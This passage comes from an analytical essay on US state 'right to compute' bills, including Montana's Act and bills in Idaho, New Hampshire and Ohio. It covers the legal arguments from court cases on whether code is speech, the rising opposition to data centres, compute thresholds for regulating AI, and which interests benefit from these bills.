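| New Hampshire CACR 6 | 9 January 2025 | 7 January 2026, House voice vote | Rejected |
| Idaho S1067 | 7 February 2025 | 10 February 2025, referral to State Affairs Committee | No vote |
| Ohio HB 392 | 7 July 2025 | 10 June 2026, House committee report | Not passed by the House as of August 2026 |
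| New Hampshire HB 1124 | 7 January 2026 | 14 May 2026, Senate voice vote | Interim study |
| South Carolina H. 4657 | 13 January 2026 | 13 January 2026, referral to House committee | In committee as of June 2026 |

Idaho's *Senate Bill 1067* (2025) is related to Montana's Act but is not a copy of it. It dates from two weeks after SB 212 was introduced, well before ALEC's model. As Americans for Prosperity describes it, the bill would have barred the state and its localities from passing or applying laws that interfere with building, training or using AI. It also treated computation as personal expression. Montana's Act allows restrictions that pass a strict test, whereas Idaho's bill, by that description, aimed to rule out a whole class of restrictions. Americans for Prosperity lists the Idaho bill separately from the Right to Compute Act.

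Some accounts overstate the movement's size. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* cites the technology outlet VKTR in listing South Dakota among the states considering such bills. This is probably an error for South Carolina, which has a bill on the official record and appears in Barkley and Chinault's survey of the states. Most of the "laws" in the headline were also still bills, since the article identifies Montana as the first state to pass one.

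In late April 2026, the Local Solutions Support Center, which opposes state limits on local government, was tracking 12 AI bills in nine states. Its *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026) divides them into three broad groups, only one of which consists of right-to-compute bills. At the time, the center considered just two of the 12 to be actively moving, including New Hampshire's HB 1124, which the Senate shelved within weeks.

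### The turn against data centres

ALEC's model reached the states as many legislators were becoming warier of data centres. For years states had competed to attract them with tax breaks. In the first six weeks of 2026, legislators in more than 30 states filed over 300 bills on data centres, and MultiState (2026) describes a shift from incentives to oversight. Bills in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma proposed to cut or end tax credits. Others in New York, Oklahoma and South Dakota would have paused construction.

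Many of these bills failed too. Colorado's legislature rejected both of its data centre bills, according to Kiowa County Press' *Both Colorado data center bills rejected* (2026). One of them, supported by a coalition of progressive and environmental groups, would have required data centres to get up to 100% of their electricity from renewable sources. It failed despite a late amendment offering a limited tax incentive. New York's legislature went furthest, passing a moratorium on data centre growth. ACLU's *Tell Governor Hochul to Sign These Bills* then asked supporters to press the governor to approve it.

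Republican officials also supported new protections. Oklahoma's governor, Kevin Stitt, spoke about energy independence at ALEC's Orlando meeting. On 6 August 2026 he held a ceremonial signing for two laws. One is meant to keep the costs of large data centres off other customers' electricity bills, and the other is meant to protect groundwater. The Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Lawmakers Mark Signing of Landmark Data Center Protections* (2026) lists Republican authors for both.

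President Trump's executive order of December 2025 sought to discourage many state AI laws, but it named data centre infrastructure and child safety among the subjects that federal law should leave to the states. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) argues that such federal efforts helped push state legislators towards those two subjects and consumer protection.

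A legislature could pass both an Oklahoma-style law and a right to compute, because the right would mainly bind agencies and local governments. The conflict is sharper for a county facing a particular project. Supporters of HB 1124 evidently expected senators to worry about this, since ALEC Action assured them in a letter that the bill would still let government deal with nuisances from data centres. The timing suggests the backlash may have hurt the bill in the Senate, but no senator's explanation confirms it, and Ohio's committee approved its bill a month later in the same political climate.

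The conflict has begun to affect Montana's own counties. In August 2025 Quantica Infrastructure proposed a 5,000-acre data centre at Broadview, in Yellowstone County. Residents worried about water and electricity rates, and more than 7,000 people signed the petition to require such projects to win approval from two-thirds of voters. *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation* (Vanderby, 2026) quotes the county commission's chair, Mark Morse, as saying, "We don't know what we have the power to do."

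Missoula County, subject to the same law, had gone ahead with its one-year halt. No court has ruled on how far the Act restrains Montana's counties, so its effect on them depends partly on how willing their commissioners are to risk a lawsuit.

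## The arguments for and against a right to compute

Supporters of a right to compute say that people already have one, because computing is a way of speaking and of using one's property, and American constitutions protect both. Keith Ammon, who sponsored both of New Hampshire's measures, compared computing to speech in an email of 13 March 2026 that Business NH Magazine quoted. Every computer consists of logic gates, tiny circuits that perform operations such as AND, OR and NOT. The First Amendment, the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech, stops government from restricting how people combine letters unless it has a compelling reason. Ammon wrote that his bill would protect combinations of logic gates in the same way.

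### What courts have decided about code

Federal appeals courts considered a similar comparison around 2000, when they had to decide whether computer code is speech. Two of the cases concerned encryption software. The US government required a licence to export it, and counted posting it on the internet as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code (the human-readable text of a program) for an encryption method he had invented. Judge Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code is different because it can control a machine, but she rejected the idea that even a little functionality is enough to remove expression's protection.

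This ruling supports Ammon's argument less than it first seems to. Fletcher struck down the licensing scheme because officials had unlimited discretion, faced no deadline once they had referred an application to the President, and did not have to defend a refusal in court. She did not decide how strictly courts should review a rule aimed only at what code does. A dissent in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* argued that this functional side of encryption code "contains no expression". The ruling also lost its force within months, when Chief Judge Hug (1999) ordered a rehearing before a larger panel. IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice* lists the opinion as withdrawn.

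Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Officials let him export a printed book chapter containing such code but required a licence for the electronic version. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), Chief Judge Martin held that the First Amendment protects source code, and that courts should consider the code's function when they review a regulation. He described the standard as intermediate scrutiny, which lies between strict scrutiny and rational basis review. The government must have an important interest and show that the harms it seeks to prevent are "real, not merely conjectural" and that the rule will reduce them. He sent the case back to the lower court without applying the standard.

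The third case is the worst for Ammon's comparison. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, had posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, and film studios sued him under a federal copyright law. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit (2001) agreed that code can be speech. But it reasoned that a recipe achieves nothing until a person understands it and acts on it, whereas code can make a computer act at the click of a mouse. The judges compared the law to a ban on skeleton keys, some of which have a slogan stamped on them. They applied intermediate scrutiny, which they said did not require the government to choose the least restrictive means, and upheld the order against Corley.

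A right to compute mainly protects the work computers do, which, unlike a letter or a recipe, doesn't need anyone to understand it to have an effect. Under the reasoning in these cases, someone who publishes a program has a serious free speech claim, someone who merely runs one has a much weaker claim, and the owner of a data centre has a weaker claim still. Fletcher contrasted the encryption rules with building permits. A hostile town could use a permit requirement against a newspaper's printing plant, but the Supreme Court has treated such requirements as too blunt a tool for censorship to strike down in advance.

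Montana's Act therefore requires more of government than these courts did. It protects the use of computers as well as the publication of code, and it recognises an interest as compelling only if less restrictive means cannot achieve it. Supporters disagree about whether the right is new. Taylor Barkley, writing in the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025), insists that it merely affirms an existing right. Morabito told New Hampshire legislators that HB 1124 would enshrine a "new" right, which is correct as far as the strength of the protection goes.

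A legislature may protect more than the constitution requires. Barkley and Chinault argue that it should make an implicit right explicit once regulators turn their attention to a new technology. Their argument is reasonable, but it has to rest on the benefits of the extra protection, since the First Amendment does not require that protection. Montana's Act would not have helped Corley, because it leaves intellectual property remedies and federal law unchanged.

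The property argument is most persuasive for a laptop at home. Barkley compares the computer with the abacus and the slide rule, as an aid to human thought that government should not ration. Yet ownership has rarely exempted people from safety rules. Drivers need licences for cars they own, and Montana's courts already read the state's property right as subject to the power to protect public health and welfare. In *CACR6 (Right to Compute)*, a letter supporting New Hampshire's proposed amendment, the data scientist McCalmont compares computing with firearms, which he would not want the government alone to possess. The US Constitution expressly protects gun ownership, but American law still allows background checks, so the comparison also supports a good deal of regulation.

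### Who should have to prove the case

Kevin Frazier makes the main argument against rational basis review in his newsletter, Appleseed AI. He compares judges reviewing economic laws to a vice president reviewing a manager's order that sales staff write to customers by hand. The manager has no evidence that this will help. The vice president admits this but upholds the order for reasons of her own, such as the chance that the staff will become better writers. Frazier argues that such deference gives legislatures a reason not to gather evidence, because a detailed record would only invite a closer look. He would keep deference for most laws but not for those on AI, which people use to write, do research and start businesses.

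Frazier expects that the Act will require Montana's legislature to justify its own AI laws, although a later statute can override the Act. The podcast notes for Frazier and Cotton list him as a senior fellow at the Abundance Institute, so his views are not independent of the campaign for these bills.

Adam Thierer told Pluribus News that a right to compute reverses the burden of proof on innovators, who become "innocent until proven guilty". The phrase comes from criminal law, where the state accuses a particular person of a past act and a mistaken conviction is a grave wrong. A legislature that writes a safety rule for bridges or medicines that do not exist yet is not accusing anyone, and if it wrongly rejects a rule, the people hurt may have had no part in the decision.

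Judges have reasons to defer to legislatures. A legislature often has to act before the evidence is complete, and it can hear from many affected groups and amend a law that works badly, while a court hears one dispute at a time. In the early twentieth century the US Supreme Court reviewed economic laws much more aggressively than it does now, and in 1905 it struck down New York's limit on bakers' working hours. It largely stopped such aggressive review in the late 1930s. The Second Circuit judges followed the later, more deferential approach in Corley's case. They saw a choice between hampering some communication and tolerating some unlawful decryption, and left it to Congress.

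Barkley replies that the Act only adds a barrier for regulators, who may still act when they have a good enough reason. This is a fair reading of the text, but other supporters describe a higher barrier. Chinault, in *Testimony in Support of HB 1124*, told New Hampshire's House committee that the bill requires "demonstrable harm, not speculative risk", and Morabito wrote of "tangible, proven threats". Neither phrase is in the bill, which requires a restriction to be demonstrably necessary. A government could show this with good evidence that harm is likely, and the bill's list of compelling interests includes preventing nuisances. If judges adopted the supporters' stricter reading, a new kind of hazard might have to injure someone before government could respond.

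Morabito also wrote that government would have to justify new burdens "before they can take effect". But nothing in HB 1124 delays a new rule, which would apply from its effective date until somebody challenged it and won.

Thierer's evidence for a presumption in favour of innovators is economic. *R Street Testimony in Support of OH House Bill 392* (Thierer, 2026) contrasts American "freedom to innovate" with European regulation. It counts 18 American companies among the world's 25 largest digital firms, against two European ones, and reports that the US digital sector supported 8.9 million jobs in 2022. The gap is large, but the two economies differ in many ways besides regulation, including venture capital and a common language. A bigger problem for the bill is that the American firms gained their lead while courts were reviewing ordinary economic laws under the rational basis test, so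 although light regulation may have helped them, it did not depend on strict scrutiny.

The intermediate standard that Martin described would answer most of Frazier's complaint. The government would have to produce evidence of a real harm and show that its rule helps, so a judge could no longer uphold a law for an invented reason. But the government would not have to rule out every less restrictive alternative, which is the hardest part of strict scrutiny to satisfy when a technology is changing quickly. None of the bills modelled on Montana's Act uses this standard.

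### Harmful conduct and powerful tools

Supporters also argue that the law should punish harmful conduct rather than restrict tools. Barkley and Chinault point out that a driver who follows Google Maps into a traffic violation still gets the ticket. Federal agencies and several state attorneys general have confirmed that existing laws apply to automated systems. A general-purpose tool has far more harmless uses than harmful ones, so restricting it mostly affects people who have done nothing wrong. Barkley adds that rules against bad conduct stay useful longer than technical mandates, which write today's assumptions into law.

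Barkley and Chinault give California's SB 1047 and Colorado's AI Act as examples of what a right to compute should guard against. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered AI models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. Barkley and Chinault introduce the bill with the example of a family that needs special approval for a home server. A powerful home machine running 100 trillion operations a second would take about 30,000 years to reach 10^26 operations. They concede that the bill was aimed at the largest developers, but object mainly that it would have set a "permission slip" precedent for lower thresholds later. "Permission slip" is a loose description, since SB 1047 did not require a licence to train a model.

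Colorado's 2024 Act fits their argument less well. As passed, it had no compute threshold. Its duties applied to AI that makes or substantially influences consequential decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money, so it regulated a use more than a tool. Barkley and Chinault complain that it swept in small businesses. It did cover some, but it exempted many firms with fewer than 50 employees from its heaviest duties. Montana's Act appears to borrow from Colorado's. It defines critical AI in much the same words and also excludes spreadsheets, spam filters and many chatbots.

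Punishing conduct works well when the harm is limited and the police can find the culprit, but badly when one act can cause enormous damage or nobody can undo it. The trial judge in Corley's case, whom the Second Circuit quoted at length, made this point about copying. A book pirate once needed a printing press, and the copyright owner could trace the copies back to it and stop the copying there. A decryption program can spread around the world before anyone reacts, and each recipient can pass on perfect copies. The same is true of an AI model that its developer publishes for download. If the model gives someone real help in building a biological weapon, the developer cannot recall it, and prosecuting that person afterwards is a poor remedy.

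Acting earlier requires a way to decide which models to examine, and the case for a compute threshold is that it provides one. Developers know roughly how much computation a training run will use before they start it, but learn what the model can do only afterwards. More computation has generally produced more capable models. A high threshold also exempts nearly everyone, because very few organisations can afford that much computation.

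The measure is crude, however, because better training methods let developers build equally capable models with less computation. A fixed threshold therefore gradually misses models it was meant to catch. Lowering the threshold brings in smaller developers, as Barkley and Chinault fear. Barkley calls the thresholds in President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked, "arbitrary". Yet the order made some effort to match the threshold to the danger. It required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but set the threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

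A narrow computing threshold could probably pass the Act's test if crossing it triggered a duty to test the model for specified dangerous abilities. Harmless systems such as weather models could be exempt, and the agency could review the number every year. An opponent would argue that the state should assess models' abilities directly, because that is less restrictive than counting operations. The state could answer that it needs some way to choose which models to test, and that testing all of them would burden far more people. It would still need evidence that models above the threshold are more likely to be dangerous. The Act's preamble mentions industry leaders' concern about high-risk uses, which helps show that the state's interest is serious, but it does not connect the risk to any amount of computation. It refers to "some applications" of powerful computing, and a developer could quote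 that phrase to argue for regulating applications instead.

The two sides disagree less about precaution than their slogans suggest. Montana's Act requires the operator of an AI-controlled power plant to have a risk management policy even if nothing has gone wrong there, and Barkley and Chinault approve of such rules for critical infrastructure, where an AI system controls something dangerous. Advocates of thresholds would also act early on systems that may be dangerous wherever people use them. Which view is right depends largely on how much harm a general-purpose model could do outside settings such as power plants, which a legal test cannot determine.

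### Who gains

Critics cited by Gizmodo warn that these laws, like right-to-work laws, are presented as protecting individual freedom but could mainly benefit large corporations. In *Interested Party Testimony*, Rutschilling (2026) asked a state Senate committee, on behalf of the Ohio Environmental Council Action Fund, not to add HB 392 to a package of data centre rules. He said that a very large data centre uses one to five million gallons of water a day and that Ohio had more than 70 such projects planned. HB 392 would make a town prove a compelling interest in court, under a definition that "pointedly does not name protecting a local water supply". A town might argue that its waterworks count as critical infrastructure, which is on Ohio's list, or that draining an aquifer is a public nuisance, but it would have to pay lawyers to argue this against a company with much more money.

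Some supporters openly want this protection for data centres. Reason Foundation's *New Hampshire House Bill 1124 would guarantee the “Right to Compute”* (2026) named data centre moratoriums and "discriminatory energy use regulation" among the measures that the bill should make legislators weigh carefully, and predicted that the bill would drive investment. The think tank also wanted the nuisance exception narrowed so that towns could raise a nuisance only before approving a data centre. Otherwise, a newly elected council could declare a finished building a nuisance after the previous council had approved it.

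The worry is reasonable, because a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars in reliance on a permit deserves some security. But neighbours often can't judge the noise of cooling fans or backup generators until the equipment is running. Under Reason's amendment, a town that discovered the problem in the second year could no longer use the nuisance exception to deal with it. In its Ohio testimony, Reason Foundation also objected to the exception for harmful AI-generated content, which it feared would let the state punish AI companies for what their users do.

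Trade groups have supported the bills too. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce testified for HB 392, and NetChoice, an association of leading internet businesses, backed New Hampshire's bill in Hedger's *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026). The industry has a lot at stake. According to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* (2026), local opposition blocked or delayed an estimated $156 billion of data centre development in 2025, and New York's governor has since imposed a temporary moratorium by executive order. The share of data centre bills that would create or increase incentives has also fallen, from about 32% in Bernard's earlier count to about 11% for the 2026 sessions, according to his *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (2026).

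Supporters answer that restrictions on computing hurt small users first. Chinault argues that startups, students and researchers are the least able to handle permits and compliance costs, which large firms can absorb. McCalmont fears that government control would leave AI to a few companies with political connections. Barkley and Chinault add that limits on home equipment would push people towards large cloud providers, and that limits on open-source models would stop developers from sharing tools that many researchers use. These fears have some basis, because licensing often favours established firms. They apply less to rules with a high compute threshold, which burden only the biggest developers, and hardly at all to a county's limit on a 5,000-acre data centre.

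Supporters can also point out that the right to compute leaves local governments more power than some alternatives. The Regulatory Review reports that West Virginia has forbidden its counties and municipalities to limit the creation of data centres "in any way". A Montana county, by contrast, may still impose a limit that it can justify.

A bill written mainly for individuals could protect personal equipment and the publication of software, and leave zoning and electricity rates to the ordinary rules. It would still protect families with home servers, and most students and open-source developers. Small firms that rent computing from data centres might object that local limits raise their costs, but they can usually rent from another county or state. New Hampshire's failed amendment at least confined the right to individuals, while Montana's Act and the bills that followed it give the same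 protection to a household and to the owner of a data centre campus.
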